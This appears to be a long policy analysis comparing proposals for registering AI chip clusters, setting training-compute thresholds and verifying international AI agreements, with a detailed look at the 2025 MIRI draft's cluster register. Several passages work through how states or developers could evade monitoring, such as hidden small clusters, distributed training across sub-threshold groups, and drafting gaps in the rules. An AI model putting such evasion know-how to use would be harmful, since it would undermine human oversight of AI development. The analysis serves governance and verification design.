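If every chip in the run still holds a snapshot, inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting the run by sampling 29 chips when it used 10% of the total, 299 when it used 1%, and about 3,000 when it used 1,000 chips out of a million. An adequately staffed agency could manage samples of these sizes.

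But the formula only works if inspectors could have picked the chips used for the run. If those chips are missing from the list, the chance of detection is zero, no matter how large the sample. In the third part of Shavit's scheme, governments therefore monitor the supply chain to prevent anyone from building up a large stock of untracked chips. This is more realistic for AI chips than for most goods because their manufacturing is concentrated.

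Shavit's method needs chip software that owners cannot secretly alter and a test of training records that developers cannot fool with fakes. He acknowledged that both were unsolved research problems. His paper is the clearest technical argument from 2023 for a registry, because it shows that inspectors who know where all the chips are can learn a great deal by checking a few of them.

### Certifying countries instead of inspecting facilities

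In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave individual companies and projects to national regulators. It would check whether each country had adopted the international standards and was enforcing them. Scholefield and colleagues report that the proposal suggests 10^24 FLOP as a threshold for regulation, the same number as Miotti's ban.

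Certified countries would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. This would give any country that wanted to sell to the rest of the world a reason to regulate its own developers. One of the models is ICAO, which audits national aviation authorities and leaves them to inspect the airlines.

Under this approach, no foreign inspector would need to enter a private data centre, which would remove one of the main objections from companies and security services. The international body could be small because national regulators would do most of the work. It could also start before anyone had solved the technical problems Shavit described.

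Certification tests whether a government is regulating others. This works when a company breaks the rules and the government wants to stop it, but works badly when the government itself is behind the violation, which is the case that rival powers worry about most. The proposal also covers only civilian AI. The trade penalty is uneven, because losing access to foreign markets would be disastrous for a small exporter, while other countries would find it very costly to cut off the United States or China.

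The two approaches could work together. A national regulator would probably want its own list of large clusters, and an international body could ask for a copy. Under certification alone, though, other countries would have to trust that the list existed and was accurate.

### A reporting duty without a size

Of the treaty texts and open letters of 2023, Miotti's treaty text came closest to a registry, but it has large gaps. Miotti asks for amounts and locations, but not for chip types, serial numbers or network links. Unlike the INF negotiators, he sets no date for the first report and no interval for updates. The "relevant international authorities" that would receive the reports might not exist when the treaty took effect, because the agency depends on later negotiations, as does the right of independent evaluators to investigate inside a country.

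The treaty's biggest omission is that it never defines the size of a "large concentration", because the definition of "advanced hardware" does little to narrow the scope. That definition covers any powerful chip that can be used to build a system above the Danger Threshold. One H100 can do that in about three weeks. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so many home computers could do it in roughly ten weeks to eight months.

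The cap implies a rough threshold for declaring clusters. At 50% utilisation, about 64 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. To make a forbidden run on an undeclared cluster take longer than that, the parties would have to require declaration of any cluster with 64 or more chips. The MIRI draft later set the threshold at 16 chips, which would lengthen the same run to about four years. Studies from 2024 onwards examined what states should declare and how others could check it.

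A government that joined Miotti's treaty could reasonably have read "large" to mean thousands of chips, and so left out a room with 100 H100s. Those chips would cost about $3 million at 2025 prices and could cross the Moratorium Threshold in under eight months.

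## From training caps to declared facilities, 2024 to mid-2025

Proposals from 2024 and early 2025 began to specify in numbers which facilities operators would have to report. Andrea Miotti and Tolga Bilge, who had each drafted a treaty in 2023, wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with two co-authors for ControlAI, a non-profit concerned with the security risks of advanced AI. Their plan has three phases. Countries would first adopt laws and set up institutions strict enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international institutions to prevent rivalry between governments or a rogue developer from undoing those controls. After that, researchers would work out how to build powerful AI that people can control.

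### Licences for data centres

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes three kinds of licence that a national regulator would issue. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP. Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence to operate above 10^17 FLOP/s, and companies would need a third kind to build applications on a licensed model.

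The compute licence applies above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 101 H100s at 989 trillion FLOP/s each. Miotti's treaty lacked a threshold of this kind. An operator above the limit would have to track its hardware and check who its customers were. It would presumably also have to tell the regulator where the data centre was and what it contained, which would give the regulator a national list of clusters.

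The two limits complement each other. At 50% utilisation, a cluster just too small to need a licence would take more than six years to complete a 10^25 FLOP run. A developer trying to avoid both licences would have to wait that long or link several small clusters without being detected.

But ControlAI does not say at what precision to measure speed. At 8 bits, where an H100 is about twice as fast, 51 chips would be enough to cross the limit. It is also unclear whether a cloud company with ten sites of 50 chips each counts as one provider above the limit or ten data centres below it.

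ControlAI repeated both thresholds in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), which it sent to the White House science office in March 2025. The submission also calls for an international deal under which countries such as Britain, France and China would adopt American standards and impose equivalent rules on their own companies and governments. It names no international body to receive countries' lists and gives no country the right to inspect another's data centres. Each regulator would know what was on its own territory, which would do little to reassure a government worried about its rivals. China also seems unlikely to accept standards written in Washington, so a negotiated text would have a better chance.

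Readers who discussed *A Narrow Path* online raised two objections that apply to most registries. One reader repeated the point that better algorithms gradually loosen any hardware limit. Another asked who should control the switch that shuts a model down, since a cloud company would lose money by using it and might hesitate. That reader suggested a fairly simple legal solution, which was to give the switch to the regulator and let companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly.

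### A treaty built on audits

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty that relies on auditors instead of a list of machines. Their proposal, which follows a review of earlier agreements, would subject any developer above a compute threshold to audits of its models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty is conditional because it would restrict developers only if the auditors found a serious problem.

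This has a political advantage, because a government that doubts AI is dangerous could sign without yet agreeing to stop anything. Several of the institutes already exist, so the parties would not have to build an agency from nothing. However, Scholefield and colleagues name institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, and none in China. A network of only those institutes could not audit Chinese developers.

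The weak point is the audit of the model. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can change a model's score a lot, and nobody can anticipate every situation in which a model might do harm. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also report a disagreement about the burden of proof. One researcher, Righetti, wants tests convincing enough to persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil want developers to prove that their systems are safe. If the tests are poor, the choice matters a great deal, because an uncertain result would let the developer continue under Righetti's approach but not under Miotti and Wasil's.

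Audits also reach only the developers that auditors know about. A company that openly trains a large model will be easy to find, but a government running a secret project will not volunteer for an audit. A cluster registry would give the network a list of sites to ask about, and knowing where the clusters are would make a pause order much easier to enforce.

Other proposals from 2024 avoided relying on a single number. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the campaign group PauseAI combined a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a model's parameter count and whether it was expected to be more capable than GPT-4, while conceding that capabilities are hard to predict. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed a framework convention with thresholds of "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk. An international joint laboratory would develop systems above the lower threshold, and nobody could develop systems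 above the higher threshold until adequate controls existed. These risk categories match people's fears more closely than FLOP does, but inspectors can't measure them on site.

### Limits built into the hardware

In March 2025 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, published *Keep the Future Human*. He proposed worldwide limits of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP/s on inference (running a finished model). Developers in the United States would have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

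The inference limit equals about 101,000 H100-equivalents, a thousand times ControlAI's licensing threshold, but it caps how fast an AI system can run rather than determining which clusters a state must declare. A very fast system could do in a day what takes people months, even if its training broke no rule. Meta's Prometheus site, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents, could exceed the inference limit several times over if it ran a single system. At 50% utilisation, it could reach the training limit in about a month.

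Aguirre also counts training compute more broadly than most. His total covers every computation that contributed to the model, including the work other models did to produce its training data and the computation behind those models, going back to the point where a person made a significant change. If a company uses a huge model to write millions of solved problems and trains a smaller model on them, Aguirre's total for the smaller model would include the huge model's share. A rule that counted only the last step could classify the smaller model as low-compute.

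This closes an important loophole, but it makes a cluster registry less useful. Inspectors can use the number of chips at a site to calculate the most computation that site could have done in a month, but they can't use it to learn about data that a different company's model generated two years earlier in another country. For that, they would need the developer's records and some way to test whether the records were complete.

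Aguirre would rely largely on the chips to enforce the limits. A chip could run only a fixed amount of training or inference before its user had to get new permission, and whoever issued permissions could turn a model off by withholding the next one. Chips could also cap a model's speed, or produce cryptographic proof that a training run used particular code, data and amounts of compute. Inspectors would need to visit far less often if these mechanisms worked. But the mechanisms would have to work on hardware that its owner controls and may want to tamper with, and governments would still need to know where the chips were until they trusted the mechanisms.

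Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also concentrates on the largest projects. He describes frontier systems as those whose training is larger than any yet carried out, and puts that at 10^26 FLOP. He also proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would start with a pilot project, expand and absorb other projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. A registry that followed this order would include American allies long before it included China.

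### What inspectors could already check

Between August 2024 and July 2025, researchers published several studies of how governments could verify such rules. Together, the studies suggest that inspectors could check a declaration of hardware long before they could reliably check what the hardware was doing.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) identified ten methods, based on reading about arms control in other fields and interviews with experts. It grouped them partly by the access they require. A state can use its satellites and other national technical means without its rival's consent, but it needs permission to inspect the rival's data centres. After Russia stopped sharing New START data, the United States lost the inspections but kept the satellites. Members of a cluster registry would be in the same position if their agreement broke down.

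Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart first published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which considers three example policy goals, in November 2024. They conclude that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. They are therefore hopeful about strong verification if governments have enough political will.

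Physical access to chips can replace technology for verifying them remotely. Suppose a state declares 5,000 chips in one building. Inspectors can count them, follow the cables between them and compare a sample of serial numbers with the list. If 5% of the listed chips were elsewhere, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Without access, the same check would require chips that could securely report their identity and location to a foreign government. Inspectors could do the count this year, while secure chips might take years to develop and would not help with older hardware.

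Physical access is less useful for finding out what the chips are computing. Inspectors can interview staff, read logs and request training records, but a government that has planned a violation can prepare all of these. The stronger technical methods that Baker and colleagues examine still need considerable research.

Baker and colleagues developed their own framework from one that the IAEA uses, then checked their findings in 18 interviews with specialists. They judged each method by its effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, cost and the time needed to set it up. Counting chips on site does well on set-up time, because inspectors need little new equipment. It does less well on confidentiality, because strangers have to enter the building. False alarms can be a serious problem even with an accurate method. If a method wrongly flagged 1% of honest declarations, a registry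 of 10,000 clusters would produce 100 false accusations in every round, and each would use up inspectors' time and some of the trust between the parties. (Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, has since compared the agency's tools with AI mechanism by mechanism.)

Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues combine the better ones into six layers. If each layer independently caught half of all violations, a violation would have about a 2% chance of escaping all six. Real layers are unlikely to be fully independent. A state that expelled the inspectors would defeat the site visits, staff interviews and equipment checks at once, so the layers that work from outside the country are worth more than their individual success rates suggest.

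*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers five families of agreements and makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics. This is sensible when planning an agreement between rivals, since a method that works only when everyone cooperates will fail when it is most needed. The paper also stresses that verification must protect each side's most important secrets. No company would show a foreign inspector the weights of its best model, for example.

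A registry has an advantage here because an inspector can count chips without seeing any weights or customer data, but the declaration itself still needs protection. Article IV of a later treaty text, published to accompany the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a rule for declared training runs that would also suit declared clusters. The international agency would keep the information confidential unless it found a violation, and would then give every party enough detail to judge the case. This reduces the risk of leaks, but honest members would have to trust that the agency's silence means it has found no violation.

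The UN Scientific Advisory Board brief of June 2025 distinguishes controlling the movement of AI hardware from changing its design. A registry mainly helps control movement, which governments could begin doing with existing chips. According to the brief, the computation needed to train frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. This growth makes the largest clusters easier to find but gives no assurance about smaller ones.

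### The proposals compared

The table compares the 2023 proposals with later ones, including the MIRI draft of November 2025. The conversions use that draft's unit of 989 trillion FLOP/s.

| Proposal and date | Receiving body | What it would cover or require states to declare | Cluster threshold in H100-equivalents | Training threshold in FLOP | Inspection right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | Agency like the IAEA | Projects above a capability or resource threshold | No number | No number | Inspections and audits |
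| TAISC, 2023 | AI Safety and Cooperation Commission | Training runs | None | 10^23 for the joint laboratory only; ban above 2.5 × 10^25 | Left to the commission |
| Trager and others, 2023 | International AI Organization | National rules and their enforcement | None | 10^24 | Checks on national regulators |
| Miotti, November 2023 | "Relevant international authorities" | Amount and location of advanced hardware | "Large", with no number | 10^21 for safeguards; ban above 10^24 | Left to later negotiation |
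| ControlAI, 2025 | National regulator | Data centres and training runs, through licences | About 101 | 10^25 for a licence | Oversight of licence holders |
| Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | Network of AI safety institutes | Development above a compute threshold | Applies to training | Threshold open to revision | Audits of models, security and governance |
| Aguirre, March 2025 | US authorities, for registration | Large training runs | About 101,000, as a cap on inference | 10^25 for registration; ban above 10^27 | Proofs and permissions built into chips |
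| UN Scientific Advisory Board, June 2025 | National government or international body | Plans to train a highly capable model | None | No number | Chip rental companies check for the notice |
| Belfield, 2025 | An IAEA for AI | Frontier training runs | Applies to training | 10^26 | Modelled on the IAEA |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Coalition Technical Body | Location, chips, serial numbers and network links | 16 | 10^22 for monitoring; ban above 10^24 | Inspection and monitoring of declared sites |

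### Why the thresholds differ so much

The cluster figures in the table range from 16 to about 101,000, and the thresholds for training bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Some of this variation reflects the rules' different consequences, since a developer can tolerate having to register at a level where a ban would be ruinous. Most of it comes from disagreement about whom the rules need to cover.

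A rule for frontier developers can have a very high threshold. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run at Belfield's 10^26 threshold would cost about $100 million and one at Aguirre's 10^27 about $1 billion. Few organisations can spend that much on one model, and most of those that can are already well known. A short list of very large sites would cover them, and universities and hospitals would not have to file anything.

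A rule meant to catch evaders has to be based on the smallest cluster that could do forbidden work, because a developer who wants to hide will use a small site and train for longer. Negotiators can calculate the limit from the training-time formula once they decide how long a secret run should take. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s corresponds to about four years for a run at its 10^24 FLOP ban. Over the same period, a ban at 10^25 allows about 160 chips, and a ban at 10^27 allows about 16,000. ControlAI's limit of 101 chips reflects almost the same tolerance for slow evasion as the MIRI draft's 16, and is higher mainly because ControlAI's training threshold is ten times higher.

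The choice of threshold greatly affects the size of the registry. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could fill at most about 200 clusters of Aguirre's size or 200,000 of ControlAI's, compared with more than a million at the MIRI draft's limit. A body that could inspect every site on Aguirre's list could inspect only a sample of those on the other two.

Low thresholds need a strong justification because critics can object that they cover machines nobody has reason to fear. Sixteen H100s would need about 400 years to complete a 10^26 FLOP run. MIRI believes that current frontier models are not yet dangerous in the way its agreement is meant to prevent, and says it is open to changing the figures. Its low limits make more sense over a longer period. If algorithms keep becoming three times more efficient each year, then after a little over four years a 10^24 FLOP run will match a 10^26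 FLOP run today. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, and a threshold chosen for today's frontier would be outdated long before then.

High thresholds have the opposite problem at first. If the largest training runs keep doubling every six months, a threshold that only the leading developer can reach this year will be a quarter of the leader's level next year. More companies will cross it, and the registry will grow without a rule change.

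Negotiators could reduce the conflict by using one threshold for declarations and a higher one for routine inspections. An operator with 100 chips could send a list of serial numbers once or twice a year, while inspectors spent most of their time at sites with 10,000 or more. Inspectors would still need to visit some smaller sites at random, because otherwise an evader could declare 100 chips honestly and use them for anything.

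## The cluster register in the 2025 MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft uses the same threshold, 16 H100-equivalents, for declaring and monitoring clusters. It also specifies the register's deadlines and upkeep in enough detail that the weak points are easy to see.

### Two versions with different institutions

An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *A Tentative Draft* warns that its writers are not policymakers or experts in international law, and that many of its numbers are guesses. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published the MIRI draft, which keeps much of its wording but replaces its institutions.

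The book's treaty would create one worldwide agency, the International Superintelligence Agency. Every member would have a vote in its annual conference. A 15-seat Executive Council would oversee the agency's staff. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold a seat, and the conference would elect countries to the other ten for two-year terms. Most council decisions would need a simple majority, so eight countries could outvote the United States and China together.

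The MIRI draft's Executive Council can take new decisions only when its two initial members, the United States and China, agree, and each can veto anything the Coalition Technical Body decides. The two countries pay for the Body and can amend the agreement without anyone else's vote. Member states monitor declared chips and the Body coordinates them, whereas under the book's treaty the agency's own staff would do the monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on evidence that their own people have collected and analysed.

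Either government seems more likely to sign the second version. But if the Body told China or the United States to move its chips to fewer sites, that country could veto the instruction. Other members would have no veto, and a country like India would give a full inventory of its large clusters to a body that two other countries control. Article V, which contains the rules for the register, does not specify who may read the register, beyond a reference to information sharing under another article. Majority voting would remove the veto, though a superpower that lost an important vote could still withdraw on 12 months' notice.

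### What states would have to file

Article V gives each state 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find every covered chip cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and file the register. The entry for a small university cluster might list its address, its hardware (24 H100s in three servers), the chips' serial numbers and a description of the network between the servers. States must supply serial numbers only "where available", so chips without a readable identifier would need another kind of label.

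Each state would then send an updated register at least every 90 days. If the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow by about a third between updates. With exchanges every six months, as in the missile treaties, it would grow by about 80%.

In between, a state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, at home or abroad, and get the Body's approval. Inspectors could watch the move. For an international shipment, both governments would have to agree with the Body on the route, custody and receipt. In an emergency, a state could move the chips first and report it as soon as possible.

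The equivalent paragraph in the book's treaty only required the state to let the agency observe, although another article already required the agency's authorisation for sales and transfers. The MIRI draft presumes approval for transfers within and between member states, so refusals should be rare. The two-week wait would be a bigger problem for an operator who needs replacement chips quickly.

The transfer rule also has no minimum size. Read literally, it would require a government to notify the Body two weeks before a student sold a single AI chip to a friend. That can't be the intention, because the draft deliberately doesn't require every loose chip to be registered, and it requires governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. An annex could exempt small transfers, but negotiators would have to write it carefully, since somebody could assemble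 a hidden cluster from many small purchases.

A broken or surplus chip counts as a working chip until the Body certifies its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision or sell parts from them without permission. Without these rules, a state could report 1,000 chips as scrap, then repair them and install them somewhere else. The rules would also create a lot of routine work. If 5% of chips failed each year, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 14 a day, and each would have to be stored until an inspector could witness its destruction.

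The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Under the draft, states should try to keep AI chips apart from ordinary computers, because mixing them makes it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. Scher and colleagues concede that operators often mix the two and that separating them may not be worth the trouble.

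### Moving small clusters without taking them

Owners would keep legal title to their chips. Sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay in place and in private hands once monitors had installed their equipment. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to larger sites, and their owners would use them over the internet. The paper is less clear about the sizes in between.

Scher and colleagues do not consider this especially onerous, because cloud customers already use chips remotely. Their argument is reasonable for most owners, but some organisations buy their own chips so that their data never leaves the building. A hospital or a defence supplier, for example, might find remote access unacceptable. Governments could buy these owners out or offer them cheap electricity at the monitored site. In the United States, the government might use eminent domain, its power to take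 private property for public use if it pays compensation.

Article V forbids dividing or reassigning chips to bring a set below the threshold, so a company with 24 H100s could not split them evenly between two offices. Existing smaller sets may stay outside declared facilities, provided that nobody networks them into a larger cluster, rotates them between sites to evade monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training.

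Consolidating chips at fewer sites would reduce inspectors' work. Scher and colleagues also want consolidation to let other countries disable a violator's chips if necessary, and they expect this possibility to deter a breakout. A register of locations would therefore also be a list of targets, and governments that feared a pretext for an attack would have a reason to leave their most valuable sites off it.

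### What counts as one cluster

The November paper kept essentially the same definition of a cluster as the book's treaty. A cluster can be chips in the same place, chips that work together on a task, or separate machines whose links add up to more than 25 gigabits per second. Both versions measured a cluster's size by computing speed alone.

A speed of 25 gigabits per second is slower than the links AI developers normally use for training but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so people with a few chips at home would not form a cluster just because they had good broadband.

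*Article II* of the book's treaty gives examples of covered clusters, including NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which combines 72 chips, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, and every supercomputer. The smallest H100 example is three eight-chip servers in the same building, which together hold 24 H100s and exceed the limit. The servers don't need to share a network or an owner. If three professors in one building each bought such a server, the university would unintentionally have a covered cluster.

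The definition covers sets of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, while the exemption for small sets covers those below 16. Because of this small drafting error, two of these servers, which together hold exactly 16 H100s, fall under neither rule. The draft also doesn't specify how far apart chips must be to count as being in different places, so two buildings on one campus could contain one cluster or two.

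The larger change to the definition came in April 2026, five months after the November paper. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) attributes the change to distributed training, in which many small groups of chips are used together over the internet to train one model. The original definition already prohibited this, because it covered any chips that work together, but it did not help inspectors find violations. Each group could be below the threshold by itself, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny any connection to the others.

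MIRI added a memory test, so the register now covers any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, or 80 for each H100. The test matters for chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. For example, if a chip had the same memory as an H100 but half the speed, an owner could keep 32 of them undeclared under the speed test alone, but only 16 with the memory test.

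MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and force an evader to use five times as many groups of chips. Technicians would have to install and maintain tens of thousands of groups, and any of these technicians might report the network. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to networks much larger than anyone has built, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The direction of the estimate seems right, because smaller groups have to exchange more of their work over slow connections.

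### How long a forbidden run would take

Scher and colleagues chose the cluster threshold partly to fit the draft's training limits, 10^22 FLOP for monitoring and 10^24 for the ban. They assume that a developer trains at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation. At an H100's 8-bit top speed, 16 of them do

16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 useful operations per second

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. At 16-bit precision the chips work half as fast, so the times double to about two weeks and four years. The 8-bit figures are the better basis for a rule, since an evader would choose the faster method. The book's treaty counts every 8-bit operation in full towards the training limits, so the evader would gain speed but could not perform more operations within those limits.

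The table gives the times for other cluster sizes. The last column comes from a phased plan in an appendix to the paper.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | How hard the authors think it is to find | Deadline in the phased plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
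| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Challenging | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Outside the register | Never |

Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could therefore pass the Monitored Threshold in just over a week without seeking approval. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far appeared harmless. They consider a two-year run "somewhat impractical", which is reasonable, although a government willing to wait that long might find it practical.

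The calculation is less reassuring for the draft's limit on post-training, which caps further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP. The limit also covers models from before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and many of them are free to download. The owner of a legal, undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could download one of these models and exceed the post-training limit after 73 days of training. Negotiators would have to lower the cluster threshold to about 1.6 H100-equivalents to make that run take two years as well, and hardly anyone would propose a threshold that low.

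### Whether 16 is too low

The strongest argument against the threshold is that it covers clusters far too small to match the largest training runs, which one estimate puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would need around 1,000 years to complete such a run, and the largest models would not fit in their memory. Even runs of that size have not yet caused a catastrophe.

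A more generous limit might require that an undeclared cluster take 50 years to match today's largest runs, even if algorithms became ten times more efficient. This gives a threshold of about 64 H100s at 16-bit precision, or 32 at 8-bit precision, which is only twice the number in the draft. The tenfold allowance is also too small if research continues, because algorithms that improved threefold each year would use it up in a little over two years.

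Scher and colleagues reject today's largest training runs as the benchmark. Nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how much training would produce a dangerous one, and MIRI gives this uncertainty as a reason for the low limits. The ban at 10^24 FLOP is meant as a safety margin, and the 16-chip cluster threshold follows from the ban. Whether that threshold is reasonable therefore depends mostly on how much training is safe, and someone who thinks current models are far from dangerous will find both numbers too low.

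The margin also has to allow for future progress. If training efficiency triples each year, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 16 H100s eight months with the methods available in one year, 81 days with those available in two years, and 27 days with those available in three. In under six years, methods could be efficient enough for 16 H100s to match the results of today's largest runs after training for two years.

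To keep a forbidden result two years away, the parties would have to lower the threshold to about five H100s after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Between three and a half and five years from the start, the threshold would cover ordinary gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

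Algorithms can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. A similar improvement would shorten the two-year run to about 100 days. The head of the Coalition Technical Body could lower the threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Inspectors would then have to find thousands of small clusters that had been legal under the old threshold.

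This is why the draft restricts research into better training methods as well as counting chips. If the restriction worked, a threshold of 16 could last for decades and might be stricter than necessary, but if it failed, the threshold would be out of date within a few years. The case for a higher threshold is therefore strongest if the research restriction can be trusted to work, and the draft does not rely on that restriction alone.

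According to the commentary with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, clusters may become quite difficult to find below 100 chips, and this growing difficulty is one reason the limit was not set lower than 16. The commentary leaves open a reduction to eight, which would double the time needed for a forbidden run to four years. According to a footnote to Article II, 16 is already twice the limit that the book describes as clearly safe.

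Under the draft's assumptions, a hidden cluster of 90 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in just over four months. Clusters of this size are hard to find, so the register would depend heavily on their owners to report them.

A low threshold can still be useful when inspectors find only some of the violations. If they found 50 unregistered H100s, they would immediately have proof of a violation. With a threshold of 1,000, they would first have to show that the chips had been used for something illegal. However, a low threshold would also mean that many laboratories failed to register through carelessness, and inspectors could not tell them apart from secret projects without investigating.

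### Starting with the largest sites

States could register clusters in order of size, starting with the largest. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sketches a schedule in which states would declare and centralise data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, followed by progressively smaller ones. This would give intelligence services time to improve their methods before they had to look for small clusters. The commentary compares this with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect.

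An acknowledged drawback of a staged approach is that it gives states more time to hide chips and set up secret data centres. It also leaves powerful clusters unmonitored for a while. In the first 40 days, a cluster of 9,000 H100s could carry out a training run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 30 times the ban's threshold, before its government had to declare it.

The phased plan in the November paper deals with part of this problem. Every owner of a covered cluster must report it to their own government from day 1, whatever its size. Only the search for clusters proceeds in stages. On day 1, monitoring begins at sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, and officials go to the major data centres to stop anyone from taking chips out. Authorities should have located and begun monitoring clusters above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would spend the next two years on the rest. An owner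 who decided on day 50 to hide some chips would already have either reported them or broken the law by not filing a report.

But this plan conflicts with Article V, which gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate everything. A government could meet that deadline by filing whatever chip owners had reported. If its police then found an unregistered set of 50 chips in the tenth month, the government would have violated the agreement even though it was following the plan's timetable. Negotiators could avoid this by writing the longer deadline for small clusters into the treaty, so that an honest late discovery would not count as a violation.

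Scher and colleagues expect the early phases to cover the vast majority of chips, because relatively few facilities hold most of them. Epoch AI's figures suggest that there could still be many facilities to monitor. If the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents outside the sites Epoch AI tracks were in sites of 10,000, there would be 1,500 more sites, nearly ten times the number on the INF lists. The plan is realistic only if governments do much of the work beforehand, and it does assume that they are already tracking clusters above 1,000 when the agreement takes effect.

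Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Registering only new chips might be simpler, but it would leave the old ones unmonitored, and they would still pose a risk after new production outnumbers them, as it soon will. One per cent of the chips sold through 2025 is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. A single cluster of that size could pass 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half.

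A partial register could exist before the agreement itself. The paper describes a hypothetical sequence of political steps in which the United States and China would begin with limited declarations about hardware. In the second stage, they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware those systems use and the locations and capacities of data centres. Binding limits would come later. When the first full register arrived, each government could compare it with the other's earlier voluntary reports and ask about any previously reported site that was missing.

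## How a registry would enforce a training limit or a pause

Even a complete and accurate register would not stop anyone from training a forbidden model. A correctly declared cluster of 10,000 H100s, running at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, would reach the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 17 minutes. It would reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, above which the draft bans training, in about 28 hours. Between the register's 90-day updates, the cluster could do 77 times the computation that the Strict Threshold allows for a single run, and its entry in the register would not change.

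Inspectors would use the register to find the compute clusters. Article IV of the draft sets out which training runs need permission, and Article VII lets inspectors check what the chips are doing.

### One permitted run

A company might want to use this cluster to train a model that translates legal documents, in a run that needs 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is half the Strict Threshold but 50 times the Monitored Threshold, so the company would need permission.

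The company's government first reports the planned training run to the Coalition Technical Body. The report must include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. The Body's staff can examine the data only under supervision, and a log records what they open. If they don't get enough access, the Body can refuse the run. The Body also approves in advance a set of small changes that the company may make during the run, and the company must report each one it makes.

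Inspectors from the United States and China then come to the site. Both sides must approve the run in writing before it starts, and either can demand changes. They check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, the Body's list of approved training techniques. An unfamiliar method could be evidence that someone had done research the agreement forbids. The inspectors may not remove any data or storage devices from the site.

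Once training begins, the Body can monitor it and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intermediate stages. If the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour, the Body can order a pause in that run or in a whole class of runs. It can also test the finished model to help judge whether the thresholds are still low enough.

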